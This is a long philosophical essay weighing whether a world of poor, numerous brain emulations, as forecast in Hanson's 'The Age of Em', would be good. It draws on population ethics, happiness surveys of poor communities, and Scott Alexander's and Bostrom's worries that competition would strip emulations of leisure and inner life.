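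An emulation world that went as Hanson hoped would look more like A+ than like Z, with a minority of rich humans and a vast number of much poorer copies. Someone could therefore approve of it without accepting the repugnant conclusion, as long as existing humans gained. Huemer points out that even someone who counts only the interests of existing people should prefer A+ to A. But the argument would not apply if people without assets lost their wages and got nothing in return.

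Hughes still has a reason to resist A+. He wants rough equality among everyone who exists, and if the people in A+ shared their wellbeing equally, each would have 2, so the original million would fall from 101 to 2. Someone who believes in equality and wants to protect the original million should therefore try to stop the other 99 million from being created. Shulman and Bostrom attribute a similar argument to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks humans have reason to oppose creating beings whose claims on resources would override their own. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö disagrees. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), he argues that egalitarians should accept the added people, who would not have existed otherwise and so have nothing to complain about. That may be true of their creation, but it is a less convincing reason to leave them poor afterwards,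 since parents cannot excuse neglecting a child by pointing out that she would not otherwise have been born.

Huemer suggests that most people reject the argument's conclusion because they imagine living in each world and choose the one they would enjoy more, which ignores how many people get to live at all. People are also bad at imagining large numbers. If a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick could be folded in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but hardly anyone guesses more than a hundred feet. People may similarly underestimate the total when they add up many small amounts of wellbeing.

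Parfit did not think large numbers explained his reaction. He argued that even if we cannot picture very many people, we can understand the belief that no number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good ones (Parfit 2016). Huemer's examples show that we should not rely on our feelings about huge populations, but they do not refute this belief, because someone could also believe on reflection that certain goods matter more than any quantity of lesser ones.

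Parfit believed something like this. He thought that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, could make the world worse whatever the gains in wellbeing, and he described the lives that would remain as "muzak and potatoes". Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, and another composer only slightly worse than Haydn, so it is hard to identify a loss that nothing could make up for. Tännsjö adds that poor lives need not be drab, since they might include all the best things along with enough hardship to leave only a little happiness overall. Parfit came to think that the conclusion was "less repugnant" if the best things survived, even if each person enjoyed them only once.

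Tännsjö also imagines a version in which the happier population is ten billion blue whales. They spend eighty years eating krill without hunger or worry, and each has a total lifetime happiness of 1,000. The larger population consists of ordinary people who are asleep for a third of their lives, miserable for another third and quite happy for the rest, for a total of 1 each. Many readers will no longer be sure that the happier population is better. Tännsjö concludes that the usual preference for the happier population comes from particular details, not from the size of the populations.

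Uploads could still afford to listen to Mozart, since playing a recording would cost them almost nothing, but they might not have time. If Parfit's concern is the right one, Hughes's rule about free time might help them more than a higher wage would.

Philosophers now treat the repugnant conclusion less as a disproof than they once did. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, report formal results showing that nobody can avoid it without giving up some other principle. In a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues 2021), twenty-nine researchers, including philosophers and economists, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They do not endorse the conclusion or total utilitarianism, and their reasons differ. Some think the conclusion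 may be true, while others think that such large populations could never exist, or that nobody has properly defined "a life worth living". The statement helps Hanson somewhat, because Hughes cannot dismiss his view just by pointing out that it implies the conclusion, but it gives no one a reason to accept that view.

Doubts about what counts as a life barely worth living make the arithmetic uncertain. Cowie, in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*, argues that we don't have a clear enough idea of what such a life is like, and that people on both sides have made claims about it without good grounds. Some defenders of total utilitarianism say it would be quite good by today's standards, while some critics say it would not. In the example above, the poorer population comes out better if a life at $1 has a wellbeing of 2 and much worse if it has 0.1, but nobody knows how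 to tell those two lives apart.

The question that divided Hanson and Hughes also matters to a more recent argument by the philosopher Jacob Nebel, who tries to derive the repugnant conclusion from what is good for a single individual. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, identifies Nebel's most controversial premise as the claim that an additional chance of existing can be better for someone. Suppose a million possible minds would each have a one in ten chance of existing with a wellbeing of 15 under regulation, but would be certain to exist with a wellbeing of 2 without it. If not existing counts as zero, each mind's expected wellbeing is 1.5 with regulation and 2 without it, so each would do better without it. But Hughes would not accept that a mind that never exists has missed out on anything, and without that assumption the comparison fails. Anyone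 who agrees with him about possible people therefore has little reason to be persuaded by Nebel's argument.

### More wellbeing from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds, including emulations, could get far more wellbeing out of the same resources than humans can. They list nine ways this could happen, some of which apply to emulations without any change to their minds. Digital minds would be quick to copy, need few resources to run, and not suffer from disease, aging or bad weather. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one.

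Emulations could also think thousands of times faster than humans. The cost of running a mind rises roughly in proportion to its speed until it is far faster than a human, and more steeply near the limits of technology, so speeding up an emulation does not produce more experienced life per dollar. But speed matters to people who, like Hughes, care mainly about those who already exist, and Shulman and Bostrom note that it is valuable even to those who see nothing good in adding new people. A human who uploaded herself and paid to run a thousand times faster could live a thousand years of experience in one calendar year.

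Most of their other examples require redesigning the mind. Evolution gave humans intense pain and brief pleasures because these helped our ancestors reproduce, and a designer could choose a better balance. Digital minds could enjoy pleasures that never became boring, or want only things that were easy to provide. Hanson assumes that nobody will be able to alter emulations much, so they would miss most of these gains. A total utilitarian might therefore rank an emulation world above a smaller population of richer people, but would rank it below a world of minds designed to be happy.

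Their analysis also shows a problem with Hughes's basic income. If every digital mind had the same claim to it as a human, each new copy would become another recipient, and the money would soon run out. An equal payment would have to fall toward the cost of running one digital mind, which would be too little for a human to live on. A basic income for everyone would therefore need limits on copying. Hughes wanted both but did not explain that the income depended on the limits.

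Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they would probably restrict how often anyone used it. A government might require parents to set aside enough money for each child in advance, or it might issue a fixed number of permits. To protect elections, it might make people share a single vote with their copies. The savings requirement seems closest to a compromise between Hanson and Hughes, because people could make as many copies as they could support. But a large requirement would prevent most of the copies Hanson includes in his arithmetic.

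They also suggest a way to divide resources between humans and digital minds that benefit more from the same resources. If digital minds received 99.99% of resources and humans the remaining 0.01%, a total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might consider it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. This split would address Hughes's fear for unemployed humans while barely reducing the total that Hanson cares about. The hard part would be keeping the agreement once humans were a tiny minority and slower than the digital minds. The split also doesn't settle whether the other 99.99% should support as many minds as possible at $1 a year or a tenth as many at $10.

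## The Age of Em: whether poor emulations would have good lives

Hanson and Hughes never settled how good life would be for an upload who earns barely enough to keep running. Hanson gives his fullest answer in *The Age of Em*. In *Choices*, a chapter near the end, he considers whether the world he has forecast would be good. He expects ems to be happier than people are today, although most would work hard for at least half their waking hours.

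### How Hanson judges his own scenario

Hanson says the verdict on the em era depends on what people care about. Many care so little about anything beyond the near future that the era doesn't matter to them. Others care mainly about the very distant future, so they will judge the era by its effect on later ages, which he leaves out of the book. To judge the era itself, he considers how warm and moral ems would be and how many creatures would find their lives worth living, and he thinks the em world does well by both standards. He adds that biological humans, though rich, would no longer be the center of attention.

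Counting lives worth living is a more lenient test than total utilitarianism, because it ignores how good each life is. By Hanson's count, a million minds living on $1 a year are always better than 100,000 living on $10, as long as each of the million is even slightly glad to exist. The standard for a life worth living can be very low, as in Hanson's remark, included in Goodreads' *The Age of Em Quotes*, that "lives of quiet desperation can still be worth living".

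Hanson expects ems to do much better than that, partly because "productive people are happier". In the book's *Introduction*, though, he describes his claims about the em era as educated but "often weak guesses".

Hanson does make some recommendations in *Choices*, including faster research on models of brain cells. He may recommend this to give people more warning of the transition, rather than to bring ems about sooner. Ems require three technologies, and the last to arrive determines how the transition goes. Hanson expects a narrow transition that takes people by surprise if cell models come last, and a broad one that people can see coming if computers do. Someone who thought ems were inevitable, and did not especially want them, could therefore still want the cell models finished early.

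### What people want from the future

Hanson's claim about warmth and morality relies on *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013), a psychology paper that reports eight studies with 595 participants in total. Participants imagined society in 2050 after a single change. In three studies, governments had limited climate change, relaxed abortion laws or legalized marijuana. In the other five, particular religious groups had become more powerful. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in its problems and progress (such as crime, inequality and technology), in people's character and in their values. The researchers then compared these ratings with what the participants supported in the present, such as acting on climate change or voting for a Muslim politician.

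Benevolence, meaning how warm and moral people would be, was the only kind of rating that consistently predicted support independently of the others. Participants were also somewhat more likely to support a change if they expected it to reduce crime, poverty and disease. But according to a passage Hanson quotes in his blog post *What About The Future Matters?*, this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for benevolence.

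The study does not establish Hanson's inference that most people surveyed cared little about the future of pleasure, wealth, poverty, freedom or disease. Suppose everyone who imagines legal marijuana thinks poverty is terrible but expects the law to have no effect on it. Their ratings of future poverty will be nearly identical, so those ratings cannot predict who supports the law, however much everyone cares about the poor. Controlling for benevolence creates another difficulty, because someone who expects people to become kinder probably also expects less crime. Support that seems to come from expected kindness may come partly from the hope of safer streets, and the two would be hard to separate with an average of about 74 participants per study.

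The researchers wanted to know what makes people support social change. In Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013), Bain praised a campaign in Salina, a deeply conservative city in Kansas, that persuaded residents to save energy by talking about improving the city rather than about climate change. He advised policymakers to build community into their proposals and to tell voters about it. That may be good advice for winning a vote, but it does not tell us which futures are good for the people in them, since a society of kind and honest people would score well on benevolence even during a famine.

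Hanson does not think much of this standard either. In his blog post he called the result "pretty sad", because future people will care about many things besides their own benevolence and may wish we had too. He suspected people talk about the distant future largely to show their neighbors that they support good behavior. He also doubted the study's statistics. When he says ems do well by this standard, he is mostly predicting how readers would react if they got to know ems.

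Hanson expects ems to be more honest, agreeable, cooperative and trustworthy than people today, partly because each clan is legally liable for what its members do. But he also expects them to flatter their bosses more, share less and discriminate against less common clans.

### Why he expects ems to be content

Poverty hurts humans largely through hunger, illness, dirt and early death. Virtual reality would spare ems the hunger and dirt, and Hanson thinks they need not suffer illness or unexpected death either. Even a poor em can afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of its own time. If its hardware failed, it could restart from the backup and lose only the few minutes since.

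He also expects ems to like their work. Most would be copies of workaholics, and most would have office jobs. Employers would usually copy whole teams together, so an em would work, relax and eventually retire among friends. Most would remember agreeing to the purpose for which they were copied, which would make them more grateful than we are to exist. Hanson also expects that ems would usually have a right to suicide. An em who could refuse to make copies and could end its own life would have some protection against a life not worth living, but a stolen copy would have neither safeguard.

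Poverty would also bring little shame if almost everyone were poor, and Hanson expects wages to vary little from one em to another. But he expects bosses to run faster than their workers, faster ems to have higher status, and ems to sort themselves into classes by speed, so an em might still be ashamed of being slow.

Retirement is less secure than it appears. If the em era lasted two calendar years, a typical em that retired to a hundredth of its working speed would experience only about twenty subjective years before the era ended. Retirees might not be kept running after that, and Hanson accepts that a collapse or revolution could kill them.

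Caplan gives a related defense of subsistence for ordinary humans in *Good News About Subsistence*. He argues that even if population growth eventually made children so expensive that the average person could support only two, people could still have wonderful entertainment, art and virtual reality. Anyone willing to have one fewer child could spend the savings on pleasure. Ems would also have cheap entertainment, but they couldn't save money by making fewer copies, because each copy would earn its own living.

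In January 2015, an online reading group discussed a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a post titled *Superintelligence 18*. A commenter addressed as Robin, evidently Robin Hanson, objected to comparing ems with slaves. He wrote that most humans who ever lived were poor, but the typical poor person did not live like a slave, and that ems would have surroundings we would consider very luxurious. Another commenter replied that luxury can give only so much pleasure, and that competition would favor ems who were indifferent to it and gave all their attention to their jobs. Hanson answered that surroundings could be luxurious without being distracting. That explains why employers might permit luxury, but if ems no longer care about their surroundings, pleasant ones will add little to their wellbeing.

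### Was subsistence the usual human condition?

Hanson points out that most humans before industrialization lived near subsistence, as almost all animals have. If poverty alone made a life not worth living, it would have been better for most of our ancestors never to have been born. Few people believe that, so the comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks low wages are enough to make emulations' lives not worth living.

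The history is less uniform than he suggests, however. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a historian of Rome accepts that growing populations sometimes pushed living standards down, and that wages often rose after plagues such as the Black Death. But farming populations grew so slowly that a new technique, trade route, invasion or disease usually changed the limit on what the land could support before they could use up a surplus. World population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, which would not have happened if people had always been at that limit. Some societies therefore kept a surplus for centuries.

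Ems would multiply so quickly that any surplus might last only weeks, so their wages would stay near subsistence far more consistently than those of most peasants. Our ancestors found life worth living, but they often had something to spare, which makes their experience weaker evidence about ems, who almost never would.

The same essay also contains a point in Hanson's favor. It compares two hypothetical farming societies that each provide 3,000 calories a day per person. In one, people live in plaster houses with tiled roofs, own plenty of pottery and get clean water from an aqueduct. In the other, they live in thatched mud huts, have no pottery and fetch water from a well. The two are equally poor in a simple Malthusian analysis, but life in them would be very different. If some comforts cost almost nothing to supply, people can have them even at subsistence incomes. Hanson expects virtual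 reality to be one of these comforts.

### What poor people say about their lives

Surveys usually find that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives. Proto and Rustichini (2013), in *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, found that satisfaction rises clearly with national income per person up to about $15,000 a year and then levels off. People in countries below $5,600 were more than 12% less likely to report the highest level of satisfaction than people in countries at about $15,000. Money thus seems to matter most to the poor, which suggests that poor ems would be less satisfied if money matters to them in the same way. But if money matters because it buys food, medicine and safety, an em gets the equivalents very cheaply.

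Some people with hardly any money are very satisfied with their lives. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,966 interviews at 19 sites in 18 countries with people who live mostly by farming, fishing, herding and foraging. Only 64% of the households had received any cash during the study, and at most sites the estimated income was under $1,000 per person a year. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated their satisfaction with life at 6.8 on average. Four sites averaged above 8, which is as high as the richest countries, and the lowest averaged 5.1.

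Some of the gap between these communities and poor countries may come from the wording of the question. The best-known international survey asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder, and people tend to give lower answers to that than to a question about satisfaction. In the most recent comparison, the difference averaged one point. Several of the communities would still stand out after a correction of that size.

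People in these communities who had more possessions were more satisfied on average, but this explained only about 5% of the variation between individuals. Possessions and village together explained 35%. The researchers suggest that social support, trust and contact with nature may matter more than money. *Happy without money*, a smaller study in two countries, also found high wellbeing in very poor communities, with the highest satisfaction where people used money least. But in *Happy just because*, people in three Indigenous societies rated their lives only slightly above neutral. When explaining their ratings, they most often mentioned health and, to a lesser extent, social life.

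These findings support Hanson's case, because he expects ems to have good health, close teams and a trustworthy clan. An important limit is that having a low cash income is not the same as living at subsistence, since a family that catches its own fish may have little cash and plenty to eat. An em, however, depends completely on its wage, or someone else's, to pay for the hardware it runs on.

The people whom Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001), in *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, interviewed in Calcutta were closer to that position. Their 83 respondents lived in slum housing, worked in brothels or slept on the street. On average they rated their lives as a whole slightly below neutral but were satisfied with most particular parts of them. *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012), a blog post, gives some of the figures, on a scale where 1 is dissatisfied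 and 3 is satisfied:

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Life as a whole | 1.93 |
| Income | 2.12 |
| Friends | 2.40 |
| Family | 2.50 |
| Food | 2.55 |
| Morality | 2.56 |
| Life as a whole, Calcutta University students | 2.43 |

These respondents were less satisfied than the students, but much less miserable than many people would guess. Biswas-Diener, in *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, credits their relationships. Even sex workers with bad childhoods and dismal working conditions often found comfort in their children, friends and sometimes husbands. He also warns that the romantic idea of the "noble poor" is not entirely accurate. Ems would have much of what consoled people in Calcutta, including friends and partners, but few would have children, who were an important source of that comfort.

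None of these surveys measures whether a life is worth living. A woman who rates her satisfaction at 4 out of 10, which is below neutral, may still be very glad to be alive. The surveys also don't show whether a life rated 8 contains twice as much wellbeing as one rated 4. Total utilitarians need both pieces of information to compare a large poor population with a small rich one. The evidence makes it plausible that many poor people have lives worth living, but it doesn't show how far above that threshold their lives are.

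### Why the evidence may not carry over to copies

Even perfect surveys of poor humans would cover the wrong people, because most ems would be copies of very unusual humans. Caplan, at Econlib (2016), argues that the whole analysis depends on who gets copied, and that we can't predict this from any standard theory.

Hanson's generalization that productive people tend to be happy might not hold for ems. If happiness makes people productive, employers who copy the most productive workers will tend to copy happy ones. But productive people may instead be happy because success brings them money, praise and a sense of being better than their rivals. An em copied from a billionaire would have her drive but not her fortune, and everyone around it would be as able as she was, so it might work just as hard and enjoy it much less.

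It would also be hard to learn from ems' own reports whether their lives are good. Suppose two candidates for copying are equally good at their jobs and both rate their lives at 8 out of 10, but one means it and the other was brought up never to complain. Employers have no reason to prefer either, so they copy both, and within a few months trillions of ems might give the same cheerful answer for different reasons. If employers avoid copying people who complain, nearly all ems will say they are content whether or not they are.

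Hanson predicts that when an em becomes depressed or lovesick, the usual response may be to revert to a copy saved before the trouble began, rather than treating it. A survey would then find very little depression, because the depressed ems would be gone and their replacements would not remember it. But the misery would still have happened, so a total utilitarian has to count it.

Ems' memories can also overstate how much leisure they have. Hanson writes that most ems work hard most of the time, yet most remember a lot of recent leisure. This is possible because short-lived spurs do most of the work. If an em relaxes for 16 hours and then makes 100 spurs, each of which works for eight hours and ends, every spur remembers a day off. But the spurs work 800 hours in total and the original rests for only 16, so leisure makes up about 2% of the hours they live. A spur might honestly call its life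 well balanced. This matters little if the work is a pleasure, as Hanson expects, but if it is merely bearable, the spurs' answers would greatly exaggerate how good an average hour of em life is.

Writers also disagree about whether ems would enjoy their work. Hanson expects competition to bring more punishment at work than we have now, and Caplan thinks employers would use pain to motivate ems. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander fears that competition would eventually eliminate leisure and inner life altogether. Hanson can reply that ems would be free of much that makes work unpleasant for humans, such as illness, injury and tiredness carried over from the day before. A spur can start every task rested. It is reasonable to think that many ems would be content, but the case rests mainly on Hanson's account of their circumstances and of who gets copied, with only limited support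 from surveys of poor humans.

### Disowning our descendants

Hanson asks readers to look closely at the em world before rejecting it, but he doesn't insist that they welcome it. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, which he therefore wrote more than a year before the book came out, he compares them to parents deciding whether to disown a child. A father might want to disown a son who refuses to fight for his country or who works for a cigarette company. Hanson thinks the father should first consider whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is really one of his core values, or only an opinion he adopted to support a deeper value. He should also learn how his son sees his own life. Foragers often despised the ways of farmers, and farmers those of industrial people, and we would have advised them all to look more closely before rejecting their descendants.

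In the same passage, he seems to favor an em era, saying that it might contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living and might be much better able to prevent the extinction of civilization. But he accepts that people who fight to prevent such an era may be staying true to their core values. He writes "I cannot confidently say you are wrong" to those who study the lives of ems in detail and still want to disown them.

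In the book's last chapter, Hanson again asks readers to try hard to see the em world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. This is a fair request to make of someone who assumes that ems must be wretched. It is less likely to persuade someone who already expects ems to be content but objects to how they came to be that way, since hearing from the ems would only confirm that they are content.

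## Scott Alexander's objection: whether competition would leave minds worth valuing

Scott Alexander doubts that competition would leave ems with much of a point of view to consider. In *Book Review* (2016), a review of *The Age of Em* on his blog, he recommends the book and accepts most of what Hanson says would happen if ems arrived, although he expects other kinds of AI to arrive first. He concedes that a utilitarian could hardly object to people working eighteen hours a day if employers had copied them because they love it, but he worries that employers would go on changing them.

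### From time off to a single thought

Alexander pictures a range of possible worlds, with ours at one end and an economy without people at the other. Worlds where ems have time off are near our end. Hanson predicts that ems would work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, that most would still want romance, and that they would tend to be married, as productive people are now. In Alexander's illustration of this odd but still recognizably human life, a copy of Elon Musk meets a copy of Taylor Swift in a bar, looks up how often Swifts agree to go out with Musks, and gets advice from a council of his fellow copies.

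Later in this scenario, ems lose their leisure. Suppose an em surgeon performs five operations a day. Her employer lets her sleep for one night, saves a copy of her the next morning, and runs her until she gets tired. He then deletes the tired version and restarts from the saved one, so no version ever needs a second night's sleep. He can reuse a single vacation forever in the same way. Hanson does not predict that leisure will vanish, but Alexander thinks he sounds unsure whether it will and not very troubled by the possibility.

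Alexander also considers changes to the mind itself. Hanson thinks ems might suppress their sexual desire with something like castration, perhaps reversible, because sex takes time and attention and ems do not need it to reproduce. Alexander, a psychiatrist, says he can already do this with enough Paxil, an antidepressant. He expects it to happen "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em", followed by stimulants like Adderall, which help people concentrate. The main drawbacks of these drugs are addiction and harm to health, but an em has no body to harm, and its employer can reload an earlier copy if its mind goes wrong. In Alexander's example, when an em starts thinking about philosophy while drafting a contract, his employer raises his dose instead of firing him.

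The last change is to motivation. Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward centers directly, which takes surgery in a human but might take only a line of code in an em. If ems controlled their own reward centers, they could feel wonderful whenever they liked, and leisure would hardly matter. If their bosses had control, Alexander thinks they would be worse off than slaves. Hanson expects little slavery among ems, partly because owning a worker saves an employer almost nothing when wages are already at subsistence. But employers might still want to control the reward centers of workers they pay, to make them work harder.

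Alexander concludes that the drugs and the switch together would produce workers who never think, or want to think, about anything except their current task. Caplan similarly expects employers to choose docile workers. Even if ninety-nine people in a hundred refused such treatment, employers could copy the one who accepted. Hanson described this selection of values in 1994.

### The Ascended Economy

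Alexander compares this outcome with an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, though he warns that he may have misread Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the batteries end up in a car that takes a child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program. Each change raises profits. Eventually algorithms own the company too, and it sells its batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between similar companies. If every company did the same, the economy could keep growing and even spread to other planets without making anyone better off. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy and describes it as "vast, incredibly efficient, and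 utterly pointless".

Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between that and an em world that made full use of the tweaks. The ems would look vaguely human, but they would think and produce much as the robots do, and he is not sure what it would mean for them to be conscious. A total utilitarian could not draw that conclusion so quickly, because a worker with only one thought can still feel pleasure or pain, and the feelings of trillions of workers in bliss or torment would outweigh everything else in that world. Alexander partly allows for this when he says that generous wireheading would make the em world a weaker version of a universe converted into pure pleasure.

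He also came to think that somebody would probably benefit from an Ascended Economy. Two days after the review, in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), he considered how production could stop serving human wants. A company that turns mining robots into steel and a company that turns steel into mining robots could trade with each other forever, and fill the universe with both. But the first companies have to sell to humans, and the next ones have to sell to those companies, so he thinks such a closed loop would arise only by accident. Humans should also normally remain the final owners, which fits Hanson's forecast of rich, retired humans. But the workers would get nothing, and they would outnumber the owners by hundreds or thousands to one.

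Alexander ends the review by suggesting that such a world might be morally neutral, with humans living well in separate communities on income from their investments. He considers this "much better than we have any right to expect". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already judged a similar outcome much more harshly in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argues that it would be a disaster for other minds to take nearly all the resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives, even if the minds with such lives survived in undiminished numbers.

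Bostrom's paper also contains an early version of Alexander's worry. People value humor, love, games, art and friendship for their own sake. A taste for these things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not keep helping. In a scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the fittest minds do nothing but intense, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He argued that we have no good reason to rule this out, though he did not predict it.

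In a passage from *Superintelligence*, reposted on a blog as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom adds that owners could adjust their ems' moods and would choose whichever mood was most productive. That might be "joyful eagerness", in which case the em economy could be close to paradise, or it might be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. If he is right, we can infer little about how ems would feel from Hanson's description of pleasant surroundings and friendly teams, because owners could set ems' feelings separately.

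### Hanson's reply

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson claims less expertise about the value of an em world than about what it would be like, but he still thinks Alexander is wrong about what makes a life valuable. He reads Alexander as saying that creatures matter only to the extent that they have sex, time off, wandering minds and desires to do something besides work. Hanson finds this ironic, since Alexander has a demanding full-time job and also writes long, careful essays. He thinks an em economy would want many copies of Alexander "pretty much just as he is". He adds that most of the people we admire are workaholics, and he sees no reason we could not value ems who resemble them.

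This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a life without leisure has nothing worth having. Bostrom's list of things that people enjoy for their own sake includes philosophy and scientific discovery, which some people do for a living. But Alexander was defending more than leisure. In his battery company, the inventor hopes to improve the human race and the employees think of their families while they work. The final tweaks would leave workers unable to care about anything beyond the task, including the reasons for doing it. If a copy of Alexander wrote essays only because its employer had adjusted its reward center, the essays might be just as good, but someone who admires Alexander for his curiosity would have less to admire in the copy.

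Hanson also predicts that ordinary human minds will be more useful than Alexander thinks. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this does not seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A mind that wanders from its task may notice a hidden problem or opportunity. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics, and love and sex can help with relationships. All these habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects ems to repair and repurpose old mental equipment more often than they discard it. He limits this claim to the early em era and says he is not offering "any long term assurances".

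Some of his examples apply less well to ems than to humans. In a passage Alexander quotes from the book, Hanson estimates that mental performance falls by 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest, so people need to rest for about a tenth of the workday. But a spur that lasts an hour could finish before it needed a break, so employers would get the benefits of rest while paying for very little of it. Office politics often helps one worker at the expense of others, so an employer who copies whole teams has reason to pick a team that avoids it.

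Wandering attention is a better example, because nobody can schedule when to discover a problem they do not know about. It would matter most to managers and researchers, and least to a spur with an hour to finish a routine job.

### How small savings add up

A commenter on Hanson's post objected that if a modified em does the same work with 10% less computing power, companies have no reason not to use it, and its copies could take over a whole industry.

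Suppose an ordinary em costs $100 a year to run, and wages have fallen to $100. The modified em costs $90. In the reader's scenario, it also pays 5% of its wages to the researchers who designed it, which leaves it with $5. It can afford to make copies, which compete with one another until the wage falls to about $94.74, just enough to cover the hardware and the fee. The ordinary em still needs $100, so it can no longer pay for itself. When wages were higher, it could have given up some spending money to keep the parts of its mind that it liked, but at subsistence wages it has no spending money.

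The researchers then look for another saving. If each one cuts the remaining cost by 10%, the cost after *n* rounds is

*C* = 100 × 0.9^*n*

If each round of savings cuts the remaining cost by 10%, a starting cost of $100 falls to $48 after seven rounds, $35 after ten and just under $10 after twenty-two. If each saving were only 1%, it would take about 230 of them to reach $10. Hanson supposes that about a thousand useful tweaks will exist by the time ems' wages have fallen near the cost of their hardware. Many of those tweaks might be harmless improvements in efficiency. But if they removed parts of the mind, an em that had lost nine-tenths of its computation would probably have little left of the original person, even if no single tweak had made much difference.

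The reader assumed that the modified em does the same work, and this is what Hanson would deny. Let *s* be the share of computing power that a trait uses, and *d* the share of output that an em loses without it. If a unit of work costs 1 with the trait, then without it the cost is

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *d*)

Removing the trait saves money only if *s* is greater than *d*. For a trait that uses 10% of an em's computing power, the results are:

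| Output lost without the trait | Cost of a unit of work without it | Who wins the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | Ems without the trait |
| 5% | 0.95 | Ems without the trait |
| 10% | 1.00 | Neither has an advantage |
| 15% | 1.06 | Ems with the trait |

A trait can therefore be useful and still disappear. If friendship made ems 5% more productive but took up 10% of their computing power, ems without friends would replace them. A trait can also become less useful as other ems lose it. Romance may help an em get along with colleagues who feel it too, but once most colleagues no longer feel it, the em gains little by keeping it. Hanson's examples suggest that many human traits are useful at work, but he would also need to show that their benefits justify the computing power they use.

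Hanson's better defense is that it may be impossible to remove traits such as affection and humor separately. On a mailing list in June 2016, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that the brain consists of distinct modules, so an em could keep its most important memories and attitudes and "flush away cruft". As evidence, he pointed out that a device with a few hundred electrodes can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, replied that this one example does not show that the brain is any more modular than most software. He compared the brain to a tangled, decades-old financial program that survives only as machine code, and said it would be very hard to extract a simpler program that did the same job. If affection and humor share their circuits with planning and speech, almost any cut would lose more output than it saved in computing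 power, and the savings would soon stop.

The brain's complexity protects ems from losing whole circuits, but it protects them less from Alexander's stimulants. Doctors can already dull sexual desire or sharpen attention with drugs, although nobody fully understands how the brain works. Similar tweaks to ems can pay for themselves by raising output at the same computing cost. Hanson has good reason to doubt that employers could quickly strip ems down to a few useful modules. But Alexander has the better argument about narrowed attention, at least in routine jobs, and spurs would do most of the labor.

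The early em era might also be long enough for many changes, since fast researchers could fit centuries of work into it and test each change on thousands of copies. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson expects ems to look for ways to take emulations apart and modify them, and to succeed at this more than humans would have. He argues that people who want the distant future to contain things like humans should still hope that ems arrive before ordinary software takes most jobs, because human-like features would then influence later software for longer. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, he adds that human-like software has no overall disadvantage against the kinds of software we know, although he expects its descendants to change a lot. Even if both claims are correct, the features that last may not be the ones Alexander cares about, since engineers might keep the brain's way of recognizing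 faces but remove its fondness for particular faces.

An em could save a complete copy of itself and send a trimmed one to work. Storage is cheap, so the full mind would survive, but it would have no experiences until someone paid to run it. Bostrom suggests that governments could also tax minds that give up the valued traits and subsidize minds that keep them. He thinks this would work only under a single worldwide authority, since any region that protected these minds would become less productive than regions that did not. Hughes's minimum wage for uploads faced the same difficulty.

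### Whether the objection depends on biology

Alexander lists biological bodies, along with the desire and ability to have children normally, among the parts of humanity that ems have already lost, but his main argument does not depend on these losses. The ems in his range that are most like us also lack biological bodies, and he fears that competition would take away their love affairs, vacations and idle thoughts. He also says he worries about bosses controlling reward centers "even in the context of normal biological humans".

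Bostrom says more explicitly than Alexander that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. In the worst case he considers, minds gradually hand over their abilities to specialized modules until nobody conscious remains. He says the catastrophe would be that the world no longer contained "the right kind of machines". Both writers fear that ems would lose the qualities that make them matter.

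Alexander admits that his objection depends on a preference for human values. He agrees with Hanson that our ancestors would have been horrified by us, but he does not think this commits us to approving of whatever values come next. He argues that people who say they welcome any future values usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science fiction story about an ordinary spacefaring future in which rape was legal, and says that readers were furious with the author for speculating about it. He grants that his own values may be "provincial and arbitrary" but wants to defend them anyway. Hanson had already written that he could not confidently call such a person wrong, so the two disagree mainly about whether an em economy would produce minds like the ones Alexander describes, and less about whether people may reject such minds.

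## Bryan Caplan's objection: whether emulations could make up for the loss of biological humans

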